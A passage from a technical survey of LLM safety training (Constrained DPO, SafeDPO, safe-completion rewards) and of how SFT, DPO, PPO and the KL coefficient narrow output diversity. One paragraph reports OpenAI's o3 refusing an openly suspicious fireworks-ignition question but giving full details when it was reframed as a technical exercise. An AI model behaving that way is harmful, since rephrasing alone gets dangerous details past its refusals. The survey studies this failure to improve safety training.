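The limit applies to the average cost, so it doesn't make every answer safe. If 10% of answers have a cost of 8 and the rest have a cost of −1, the average is −0.1 and the model meets a limit of 0. Even the average is sure to stay within the limit only if the cost model is accurate, the training prompts resemble real ones, and training finds a solution that satisfies the constraint. Later methods use stricter constraints. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF replaces the average with a safety condition that must hold with high confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

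### Constrained DPO: relabelling for each multiplier

Constrained DPO, the method that *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* introduces, seeks the same limit on average cost without PPO. For a fixed $\lambda$, it combines the two scores into $r_\lambda=r-\lambda c$ and uses the Bradley–Terry model to draw new preference labels:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r_\lambda(x,y_1)-r_\lambda(x,y_2)\big)$$

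Ordinary DPO on these labels aims for the model

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

If that model's average cost is too high, the team raises $\lambda$, relabels the pairs and runs DPO again. In the email example, when $\lambda$ rises from 1 to 1.22, the chance that the instructions are labelled as preferred over the flat refusal falls from 55% to 39%.

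The method avoids PPO's sampling loop but still needs both scoring models, and each new $\lambda$ requires another DPO run. Like Safe RLHF, it limits average harm, so safe answers can offset harmful ones. It also assumes that DPO reaches $\pi_\lambda$, which training on a fixed set of pairs does not ensure.

### SafeDPO: no probability for unsafe answers

Kim, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeDPO*, start from a stricter requirement, that every answer the model can give must have a cost of zero or less. They replace the reward of any unsafe answer with minus infinity, so the ideal model never gives one. In the data, this means swapping the labels whenever a pair prefers an unsafe answer to a safe one. If $h$ is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one, the rule is

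$$(\tilde y_w,\tilde y_l)=\begin{cases}(y_w,y_l)&\text{if }h_w\le h_l\\(y_l,y_w)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

SafeDPO then trains on the relabelled pairs with an extra margin $\Delta$:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tilde y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tilde y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tilde y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tilde y_l\mid x)}-(\tilde h_l-\tilde h_w)\Delta\right)\right]$$

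The margin applies only to pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer. If the safe answer's implicit reward is already 3 higher than the unsafe answer's, ordinary DPO gives the pair a weight of only 0.05 in the next update. With $\Delta$ at 10, the weight is 0.999, so training keeps widening the gap. In theory the margin doesn't change the ideal model, which gives unsafe answers no probability anyway.

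The proof assumes that, for every prompt, the reference model gives at least one safe answer with a probability above some fixed minimum. Kim and colleagues consider this assumption mild because a refusal would count as a safe answer. The proof also assumes correct safety labels, bounded rewards and perfect optimization over unlimited data. When training uses a finite set of preference pairs, the proof does not guarantee safety for answers outside that set.

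Pairs in which both answers are unsafe are another weak point. The swapping rule doesn't change these pairs, so the more helpful answer stays preferred, which may be the one with better instructions. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, dropping such pairs raised DPO's safety rate by 9 points.

Kim and colleagues tested SafeDPO on a 7-billion-parameter model with about 27,000 training pairs. On roughly 3,000 test prompts, about 97% of its answers were safe according to a cost model and 100% according to GPT-4. A reward model rated its helpfulness as similar to Safe RLHF's. GPT-4 rated SafeDPO as more helpful than every alternative, but the researchers warn that GPT-4 may rate answers as more helpful because they are safer. The main results don't include a needless-refusal rate, so they don't show how much of the safety came from refusing more.

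### Safe completions: rewarding useful answers that stay safe

OpenAI's safe-completion training changes how a model learns to handle risky requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) argues that training a model either to comply or to refuse makes it depend too heavily on the user's apparent intent. For example, OpenAI's o3 refused an openly suspicious question about igniting fireworks material from a distance, but gave full details when the same question was phrased as a technical exercise.

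The new method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, begins with SFT on three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer without dangerous details, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each answer for helpfulness $h$ and safety $s$, both from 0 to 1, and multiplies them:

$$\text{reward}=h\times s$$

An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or by offering a constructive alternative. The scores for the email request might be as follows:

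| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Half the instructions, with warnings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Advice on recovering your own account | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |

The flat refusal receives little reward, so training encourages the model to offer something safe and useful instead. Beacon's separate reward penalizes unhelpful refusals on benign prompts, while safe-completion training also penalizes them on harmful ones. However, in the table's example, if the model never samples the recovery advice, training will favour the half-harmful answer over the refusal. The method therefore depends on a strict safety score and on SFT that makes the model sample safe alternatives often, and it sets no explicit limit on harm.

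Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training on two otherwise matched models, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, which could have a legitimate or harmful purpose, and about as safe as the refusal-trained model on the rest. On malicious prompts, its safe answers scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

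Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the matched models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% for the other model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the other model's 30% of the time, with the rest tied. The human preference matters because the automated helpfulness score, which also favoured the safe-completion model, gives flat refusals the lowest mark. It would therefore favour safe completions even if people didn't prefer them.

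The remaining failures were also less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of the unsafe answers from GPT-5's reasoning model were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for o3. These two models differ in much more than safety training, but failures also became milder in the matched models.

Preference pairs can express the same goal. Yuan and colleagues note that Anthropic reported preferring answers that were both more helpful and within policy when it trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A team using DPO could rank the account-recovery advice above the full instructions in one pair and above a flat refusal in another. The pair with the refusal carries more risk of likelihood displacement, because both of its answers decline the original request.

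## How much diversity each stage of training removes

SFT and preference training together can remove about two-thirds of the variety in meaning among a model's answers to the same prompt. The stage that removes most of it differs between models, and the training data may matter as much as the algorithm. Only one of the studies below compared DPO and PPO using the same starting model and training data, and the differences between them were too small and inconsistent to show that either method reduces diversity more.

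### PPO narrowed summaries and DPO narrowed stories

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) gave early evidence that PPO can reduce diversity. According to Shypula and colleagues, the team trained 7-billion-parameter models to summarize text, and the PPO summaries varied less than the SFT summaries in both wording and meaning. Karouzos and colleagues add that RLHF also made the answers to different prompts more alike. However, Janiak and colleagues point out that the SFT models coped worse with prompts unlike those in their training data.

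Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, traced the loss to DPO instead. They took 53 story prompts from a Reddit forum for writers and had each model write 50 stories per prompt at temperature 1.0. In all five model families they compared, the finished model's stories were less varied than those of its base model, which had been through pretraining but not SFT or preference training. For OLMo and OLMo 2, two predecessors of Olmo 3, the developers had released a checkpoint after each training stage, and the largest drop came at DPO.

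These figures may understate the loss of diversity a user would notice. To keep the base models on task, the researchers started each of the 50 stories with the first 20 tokens of a different human-written story, so even a very uniform model had 50 different openings to continue. The same finished model also usually wrote less varied stories when the prompt looked like a chat message than when it looked like a text to complete.

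Neither result sets DPO against PPO. The first compares PPO with SFT on summaries, and the second follows DPO through one developer's training pipeline.

### Same stages, different losses

Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity at 13 checkpoints in the training of Olmo 3, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks. They sampled 16 answers per prompt at temperature 0.6. Two lines of models went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The Think models reason before answering, while the Instruct models answer directly.

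The table shows how much each stage changed the mean embedding distance between answers, as a percentage of the base model's distance. Small mismatches in the totals come from rounding.

| Task | Think: SFT, DPO, RL | Think: left at the end | Instruct: SFT, DPO, RL | Instruct: left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 tasks | −62, −4, +4 | 38% | −38, −23, −5 | 34% |
| News summaries (XSum) | −80, −6, +6 | 20% | −37, −44, 0 | 18% |
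| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) | −60, −8, +6 | 38% | −9, −63, −3 | 26% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | −64, −6, 0 | 30% | −39, +21, −37 | 45% |
| Questions on contested values (PRISM) | −75, −3, +1 | 22% | −65, −11, −1 | 22% |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | −56, −6, −1 | 37% | −49, −9, −4 | 37% |

Both lines ended up with roughly a third of the base model's diversity, but they lost it at different stages. SFT caused nearly all of the Think line's loss. In the Instruct line, DPO removed 23 points on average and reduced diversity more than any other stage on several tasks. On school mathematics, DPO increased the Instruct model's diversity, but reinforcement learning then removed more than DPO had added.

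The story results conflict with those of Peeperkorn and colleagues, even though both teams drew their prompts from the same collection. In Olmo 3, SFT removed five to nine times as much story diversity as DPO did. The teams used different temperatures and embedding models, which may explain some of the disagreement. But the OLMo training data also changed between generations, so the earlier result may be due more to how the developers trained OLMo and OLMo 2 than to DPO itself.

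### Why the data could explain the difference

The diversity lost during DPO probably depends on more than the algorithm, because DPO removed 4 points in the Think line and 23 in the Instruct line. These losses were about 11% and 37% of the diversity that remained after SFT.

For SFT, the developers trained the Think line on about 2.3 million reasoning traces and answers from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line's 2.2 million SFT examples came from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. Karouzos and colleagues argue that because the Think line's two source models have similar tendencies, the Think model was trained on a narrow set of answers. Its outputs had little variety left by the time DPO began.

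The strongest evidence for the role of data comes from the Instruct line, whose SFT started from the Think model after its own SFT rather than from the base model. Diversity fell from 100% to 38% in the first round of SFT. The second round used the same algorithm with a different dataset, and diversity rose to 62%, with increases on 13 of the 15 tasks. DPO then lowered it to 39%, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 34%.

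This comparison still doesn't separate the effects of data and algorithm at the DPO stage, because the Instruct model started DPO with more varied answers and also trained on different pairs, including longer conversations and pairs that a GPT model had judged. Karouzos and colleagues think the starting model matters more than the pairs. Testing this would require running DPO with the Think pairs on the Instruct model and with the Instruct pairs on the Think model. Testing the effect of the algorithm would also require replacing DPO with PPO while keeping the pairs and the starting model the same.

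The last stage can't substitute for that PPO run, because its reward came mainly from automatic checks. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the Think model recovered some answers that earlier stages had suppressed because this stage had no KL penalty. But the Instruct line used the same method and lost diversity, so removing the penalty is evidently not enough to restore it.

A team whose model has become repetitive should therefore measure diversity after SFT before blaming DPO. If most of the loss happened before DPO, switching to PPO would not fix its cause.

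#### Turning off the reasoning

The Think model's low diversity could also have come from reasoning before answering. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without reasoning first. They report that this did not restore diversity on any task.

The paper's results for summaries contradict this. For Reddit posts, the finished Think model's embedding distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. For CNN and Daily Mail articles, it rose from 0.091 to 0.220. But the summaries also got much worse. On the news articles, the share of the model's summaries that a judge preferred to the reference fell from 98% to 50%, so some of the added variety probably came from bad summaries. On most other tasks, the distance barely changed, which supports the view that training had narrowed the model itself.

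### Reinforcement learning straight from the base model

Olmo 3's developers also trained models with reinforcement learning alone, skipping SFT and DPO. The six that Karouzos and colleagues tested kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average. Models rewarded for following precise instructions kept 99%, and those rewarded for code that passed tests kept 88%, although one task on which the distance doubled raised the 99% figure considerably.

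Most of these models had learned little, so they naturally resembled the base model. Their diversity therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning preserves diversity while the other stages destroy it. On school mathematics they got 50% to 61% of answers right on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. A judge comparing their stories with the base model's chose each about half the time.

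One of the six, which trained on code for longer than the others, did learn a lot. Its success rate per attempt on the programming test HumanEval was 66.5%, up from the base model's 1.6%. Its embedding distance over all answers was 0.439, slightly above the base model's 0.411. Among working programs alone, the distance was 0.071, compared with 0.123 for the base model and 0.091 for the finished Instruct model. The base model's figure is uncertain because it wrote so few working programs. Even so, the result suggests that reinforcement learning can make the good answers less diverse while the failures keep the overall diversity score high.

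### Lost errors and lost good answers

A base model's answers vary partly because many of them are wrong, and losing that variety is an improvement. To separate this from a loss of variety among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity twice on tasks with checkable answers, first over all 16 answers and then over the correct ones only.

The last column of the next table shows the drop in diversity among correct answers divided by the drop among all answers. A high percentage means that correct answers lost nearly as much diversity as answers overall.

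| Task | All answers, base → Instruct | Correct answers, base → Instruct | Share of the drop that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
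| Programs (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

On HumanEval, the drop in diversity came mostly from removing broken programs. On the other five tasks, more than half of the drop remained after excluding errors, so the model's correct answers had also become less varied. These shares are approximate, because the paper's text gives lower ones for most tasks, including 38% for MBPP, and because the base model's correct answers come from problems it solved at least twice, which are probably the easier ones.

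Losing diversity reduces the benefit of sampling many answers and taking the most common one. On school mathematics, this method raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but it raised the Think model's by only 0.4 points because its 16 answers were nearly all the same. The method also doesn't help when a model's most common answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, it made every model less accurate.

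Stories and contested questions have no correct answer, so this method can't divide their losses of diversity. The effective number of different stories per prompt, measured by the Vendi score, fell from 6.9 out of 16 to 2.6 in both lines, but a judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. This change helps a user who wants one good story but may not help one who wants ten ideas to choose from.

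### When a narrower model gives more usable answers

Preference training can make a model's answers more alike and still increase the number of distinct good answers. Suppose an SFT model writes 32 programs, of which 16 run, and 12 of those are distinct. After preference training, 28 run and 16 of those are distinct. The share of duplicates among working programs has risen from 25% to 43%, but the user has four more distinct working programs to choose from.

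Shypula and colleagues found this pattern across released models from the Llama and Tülu families. They sampled 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended programming tasks and tested 100 story prompts. The table gives their effect sizes, each of which is the difference between two kinds of model divided by a standard deviation. A value above 0.8 counts as large, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

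| Task and measure | SFT → DPO | SFT → reinforcement learning | DPO → reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code: share of programs that run | +0.51 | +3.19* | +0.10 |
| Code: distinct programs that run | +0.39 | +2.49* | −0.14 |
| Code: embedding distance, ignoring quality | −1.52* | −2.29* | −0.01 |
| Stories: quality | +1.52* | +5.79* | +0.51 |
| Stories: distance weighted by quality | +0.96* | +2.76* | +0.59* |
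| Stories: distance, ignoring quality | −1.61* | −4.67* | −0.40* |

The first two columns cover different models, so they are not a like-for-like comparison, although reinforcement learning appears to do better than DPO in them. The researchers paired only models from the same developer, so the reinforcement learning comparisons use Tülu 3, while the DPO column also includes the older Tülu 2. Tülu 3's reinforcement learning came after DPO, so the last column shows only the effect of adding reinforcement learning to a model already trained with DPO. For code, this changed quality and diversity of meaning very little. In a follow-up where every program had to return a list of whole numbers, it slightly reduced the number of distinct working programs.

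The story result also looks weaker in the raw scores. These are the averages for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 models and their base model over three prompt formats, each on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model | Story quality | Distance, ignoring quality | Distance weighted by quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32.9 | 71.7 | 9.3 |
| SFT | 57.2 | 58.6 | 19.4 |
| SFT, then DPO | 88.4 | 31.6 | 19.2 |
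| SFT, DPO, then reinforcement learning | 89.1 | 28.2 | 18.8 |

SFT doubled the quality-weighted distance. DPO then raised quality but made the stories more alike, and the two effects cancelled out. For the 70-billion-parameter models, the score fell slightly, from 19.4 after SFT to 18.5 after DPO and 18.1 after reinforcement learning. These scores support the claim that preference-trained models offer more useful variety than base models, but they don't show the large gain over SFT that the effect sizes suggest.

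### DPO and PPO from the same starting point

In the matched experiment by Janiak and colleagues, diversity did not collapse with either DPO or PPO. The DPO model's answers varied slightly less in meaning than the PPO model's on three of the four prompt sets, and slightly more on the fourth, summaries of Reddit posts.

The summary result agrees with the early finding about PPO, though Kirk and colleagues, unlike Janiak and colleagues, had trained a model specifically to summarize. The other evidence weakly suggests that DPO narrows outputs more than PPO does. But each method had only one training run, so a second run could reverse differences this small. The limit on PPO's KL divergence may also have preserved its diversity.

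No study has shown that DPO narrows outputs more than PPO under matched conditions. Output diversity fell sharply during DPO in OLMo, OLMo 2 and the Instruct line of Olmo 3, but nobody ran PPO on the same preference pairs for comparison.

### Does a higher temperature bring diversity back?

Janiak and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1.0 more than tripled the embedding distance between their DPO model's answers. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made during sampling cannot undo the collapse in diversity, and cite other work that reaches the same conclusion about temperature. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a change can make a model's answers more diverse without restoring the diversity that training removed.

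Karouzos and colleagues varied the temperature only for the base model, so their test can't show how the trained models would respond. The base model's embedding distance was 11% lower at 0.6 than at 1.0, which they contrast with the 62% lost in the Think line's SFT. The test probably understates the effect of temperature, because they also changed which tokens could be sampled. At 1.0 they sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 70% of the probability, and at 0.6 they used 95%. The stricter limit at 1.0 would have removed some of the variety that the higher temperature added.

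Other experiments on trained models agree that temperature has an effect:

- *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) tested temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0 and found that diversity kept rising. Having the model think in a mixture of languages at 1.0 gave about as much diversity as English at 2.0.
- *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) compared several versions of DPO at 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4. The versions ranked in a similar order each time, so a higher temperature did not erase the differences that training had made.
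- *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) trained some models to concentrate their probability on fewer answers than standard DPO does. On a set of hard exam questions, these models could give more varied answers at the same accuracy, because they tolerated higher temperatures better.

The last result matters most for the dispute because it shows that a model can seem to lack diversity at one temperature and still produce more varied outputs than another model at the same level of quality.

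The limits of temperature follow from how it works. At temperature $T$, a token with probability $p_i$ gets a new probability of

$$p_i(T)=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose the first token of a story decides which of four plots it follows. The base model gives each plot 25%, and after training the model gives one plot 97% and the others 1% each. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 recovers only some of the lost variety, lowering the favoured plot to 77% and raising the others to about 8% each.

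The same setting applies to every later token, including those where only one choice makes sense. If the right word has a probability of 98% and twenty wrong words have 0.1% each, the chance of a wrong word rises from 2% to 39%. The stories will stop making sense long before the four plots become equally likely. Shypula and colleagues saw this trade-off in code, where the number of distinct working programs fell when the temperature was too low or too high.

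A higher temperature can therefore restore some diversity, but none of these studies shows that it can bring a trained model back to the base model's level without a loss of quality. Testing this would require sampling the base, SFT, DPO and PPO models at several temperatures and comparing their diversity at equal quality. Until then, a team should try a few temperatures on legitimate prompts before retraining, and recheck the harmful-answer rate at the one it chooses.

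### Narrow by default, or unable to change

Users can also get variety by asking for it. A model that recommends meat dishes by default is only a small nuisance if it switches when the user says they are vegan. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested whether training also damages this ability to switch. The paper distinguishes default collapse, in which a model settles on one perspective when the prompt doesn't specify any, from a loss of steerability, in which it also fails to adopt another perspective when told to.

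The researchers used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values, such as individual choice and loyalty to the group. For each of six such pairs of values, they trained one copy of a model towards each side. They tested the copies on new questions, including some about work and family, topics they had left out of training. They ran SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO only on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF only on Llama 3.1.

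SFT, DPO and RLHF all made the models favour the trained side on new questions and follow instructions to take the other side less reliably. With SFT, the models chose the trained side on almost every new question within a small fraction of the first pass over the data, while their ability to follow instructions to take the other side declined more gradually. DPO and RLHF both constrain the model to stay close to a reference model. When this constraint was weaker, the models failed to follow those instructions more often after the same number of training steps.

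When steering failed, the models had mostly lost the ability to recognize the other side, rather than refusing to take it. When the researchers described a value and asked which of two answers expressed it, the models usually chose wrong in the same cases where steering failed. Further training on such questions restored much of the lost steerability, while the models' default answers stayed mostly on the trained side. A developer may therefore be able to keep a firm default and still steer the model toward other values.

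The models lost diversity later in their written answers than in their multiple-choice answers. Some models that could no longer pick the opposing option from a list could still argue for it in a paragraph, until more training weakened that ability too. A multiple-choice test alone could therefore overstate the loss early in training.

This training was deliberately one-sided, and commercial models are trained on a much broader mixture of data. The results also can't be used to rank DPO and RLHF, since each was run on a different model. The RLHF was unusual too, because there were only two possible answers and Dierking and colleagues could calculate the objective exactly without sampling. A team that trains a model to refuse harmful requests would benefit from running two diversity tests on legitimate prompts, one with a neutral prompt and one that asks for a specific alternative. A low score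 on the first matters much less if the model still does well on the second.

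## Why one setting changes both harm and diversity

The coefficient β sets how strongly training keeps a model close to its reference model, and the same value applies to every prompt. Lowering β makes the model concentrate on the answers that score highest. This removes dangerous answers to harmful requests if the reward ranks them low, but it also removes good answers to legitimate requests when they score only slightly below the best one.

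### One harmful prompt and one benign prompt

The ideal model for the objective that DPO and RLHF share multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales. For any two answers to the same prompt, the odds are therefore

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\Big)$$

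In an idealized example, the reference model complies with a harmful prompt 40% of the time and answers safely 60% of the time, and the reward is 1 higher for the safe answer. On a benign prompt, the reference model gives two good answers equally often, and the reward is 0.2 higher for one of them.

| β | Compliance with the harmful prompt | At least one harmful answer in 100 samples | Share of the less favoured benign answer | Chance that two benign samples differ |
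|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 40% | Almost 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 19.7% | Almost 100% | 45% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 8.3% | Almost 100% | 40% | 48% |
| 0.2 | 0.45% | 36% | 27% | 39% |
| 0.1 | 0.003% | 0.3% | 12% | 21% |

These are exact optima. Real training rarely reaches them, and real prompts have far more than two possible answers.

At a β of 0.2, the model complies with harmful requests 0.45% of the time, which would mean one or two harmful answers on a benchmark the size of StrongREJECT. But someone who draws 100 independent answers has a $1-(1-0.0045)^{100}\approx36\%$ chance of getting at least one that is harmful. Lowering β to 0.1 almost eliminates that risk but also cuts the share of the less favoured benign answer from 27% to 12%.

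How much diversity is lost for a given gain in safety depends on the ratio of the two reward gaps. If training multiplies the odds of the safe answer by $F$, it multiplies the odds of the favoured benign answer by $F^{0.2}$, because the benign gap is 0.2 times as large. Each tenfold increase in the odds of the safe answer therefore multiplies the odds of the favoured benign answer by about 1.6. With a benign gap of 0.5, that factor would be 3.2, and the less favoured answer's probability would be only 7.6% at a β of 0.2. Changing β moves the model along this trade-off, but only changing the rewards can improve it.

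In the formula, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so β values from different papers are hard to compare. A β of 0.1 can keep the trained model close to the reference model under one reward model but allow large changes under another. Before training, a team could score sampled answers with its own reward model, then compare the typical reward gap between safe and harmful answers with the typical gap between two good ones.

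### Why the optimum can be narrow

Training can reduce diversity even when it is done correctly. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the objective itself often has an optimum concentrated on very few answers. They call this concentration "mode collapse", where a mode is a cluster of likely answers.

One cause is that the odds of one answer over another grow exponentially with the difference in their rewards. If two answers start out equally likely and differ by 0.1 in reward, a β of 0.001 makes the higher-reward one about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. GX-Chen and colleagues describe this value of β as a common choice in reinforcement learning.

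The other cause is that two answers with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β. Suppose a reference model gives one correct solution to a mathematics problem 15 times as often as another. If both solutions earn a reward of 1, the ideal trained model also gives the first 15 times as often, even if β is lowered. This matters when SFT has already made the answers less varied, as Karouzos and colleagues found in Olmo 3.

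Lowering β can increase variety at first. Suppose the reference model gives one good answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the rarer one scores 0.2 higher. The rarer answer's share rises to 23% at a β of 0.2, 45% at 0.1 and 86% at 0.05, so variety peaks at a β of about 0.09, where the two answers are equally likely. In a simulation with two high-reward answers, GX-Chen and colleagues predicted that the model's preference would switch at a β of about 0.132, and it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

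#### Majorities and minorities

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) applies the same formula to disagreement between people. As with conflicting helpfulness and safety labels, training raises the raters' odds to the power $1/\beta$ when the reference model gives both answers equally often. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100. At a β of 0.1, an 80–20 split becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%. The benign prompt in the example corresponds to a 55–45 split, which becomes 88–12. The same would happen to a choice between two synonyms, where readers have almost no preference and variety does no harm.

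On harmful prompts, however, this exaggeration is useful. If 20% of the labels wrongly favour harmful instructions over a refusal, a model that matched the labels exactly would give the instructions 20% of the time. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that raters disagree on about 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, that much of this disagreement is probably noise, and that favouring the majority can filter it out. But the raters' labels alone aren't enough to tell whether a minority made a mistake or has different tastes, so a low β suppresses both.

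#### Bias from the reference model

A high β also distorts the model's outputs, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) describe in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer B to answer A, the reward model captures this perfectly, and the reference model gives A 90% of the time. The trained model still gives A 86% of the time at a β of 1 and gives B 87% of the time at a β of 0.1, so neither setting reproduces the 60–40 split.

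In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call "preference collapse", the reference model is so one-sided that the trained model ignores the minority preference or even the majority one. They sampled two answers to each prompt from Llama 2 7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that the reference model usually gave nearly all of the pair's combined probability to one answer. The reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect the reference model's imbalance comes from differences in length, since every extra token lowers the probability of the whole text.

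This is weaker evidence about variety of meaning. A long answer and a short one can make the same point but have very different probabilities as complete texts. A model can also express one idea in thousands of wordings, each with a low probability.

#### Is the KL penalty to blame?

Slocum and colleagues, like Xiao and colleagues, attribute the problem to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes it to the aim of maximizing average reward, and treats the KL penalty as counteracting collapse. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) similarly note in *Diverse Preference Optimization* that without the penalty, a model can maximize average reward by giving only one of several equally good answers.

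The two positions are compatible. The penalty consists of two parts:

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta H(\pi)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first part is an entropy bonus, and the second rewards answers that are likely under the reference model. Both have the same weight, β, so a developer who raises it to get more variety also moves the model closer to the reference model, which complies with the harmful prompt 40% of the time.

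Dropping the reference term doesn't work. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B with an entropy reward and no reference term, its text had a perplexity above 2,300, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is, and a value that high means the text is mostly gibberish.

#### How well the theory fits real models

These formulas, taken literally, predict a much larger loss of diversity than some experiments find. Janiak and colleagues used DPO with a β of 0.1, at which the optimal model would almost always choose the answer that most raters prefer, yet their model lost little diversity. Training probably stopped far short of the optimum, and a preference learned on one prompt carries over only partly to others. The theory therefore predicts the direction of a model's change better than its size.

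This explanation also applies only to the preference stage. SFT has no reward and no β, so the large losses of diversity during SFT must have another cause, such as a narrow set of example answers.

### Reverse KL and forward KL

KL divergence depends on which model comes first. The usual penalty, reverse KL, is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which averages over the trained model's answers. Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, averages over the reference model's answers and becomes infinite if the trained model assigns zero probability to any answer that the reference model gives.

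Textbooks often describe reverse KL as "mode-seeking" and forward KL as "mass-covering". The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* links each direction to a training method. SFT trains on stored answers, so it minimizes a forward KL. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty trains on the model's own answers, so it minimizes a reverse KL to the reward-weighted reference.

It is tempting to conclude that reinforcement learning loses diversity because it uses reverse KL, and that a forward KL penalty would fix this. GX-Chen and colleagues disagree. The textbook contrast holds when a model is too simple to match its target, so that it must either pick one mode or blur several together. A flexible model can match the whole target in either direction. What matters then is the shape of the target, and a forward KL penalty produces a different one:

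$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\Lambda-r(x,y)}$$

Here $\Lambda$ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. In the two-prompt example, this penalty does worse than reverse KL once both have the same harm rate:

| Penalty | β needed | Compliance with the harmful prompt | Share of the less favoured benign answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.2 | 0.45% | 27% |
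| Forward KL | 0.011 | 0.45% | 2.7% |

With reverse KL, the probability of a worse answer shrinks exponentially as its reward gap grows, but with forward KL and a small β, it shrinks only in inverse proportion to the gap. A harmful answer with five times the gap of a good alternative is then only about five times as rare, assuming the reference model gives both the same probability. To make the harmful answer very rare, the developer has to choose a β so low that the good alternative almost disappears too. The exact numbers depend on the reward gaps, but a penalty that preserves every answer the reference model gives will also preserve the harmful ones.

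*The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that replacing the mode-seeking reverse KL can prevent diversity collapse. It considers tasks with automatic checks, where models often become more likely to solve a problem in a single attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. Preserving rare answers helps there because some of them are correct. On a harmful request, it would also help a user who keeps retrying until the model complies.

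Some models may already have been trained with forward KL by accident. GRPO's developers meant to use reverse KL, but GX-Chen and colleagues cite work suggesting that the way GRPO estimates its KL penalty may in effect have used forward KL.

### When DPO treats every label as certain

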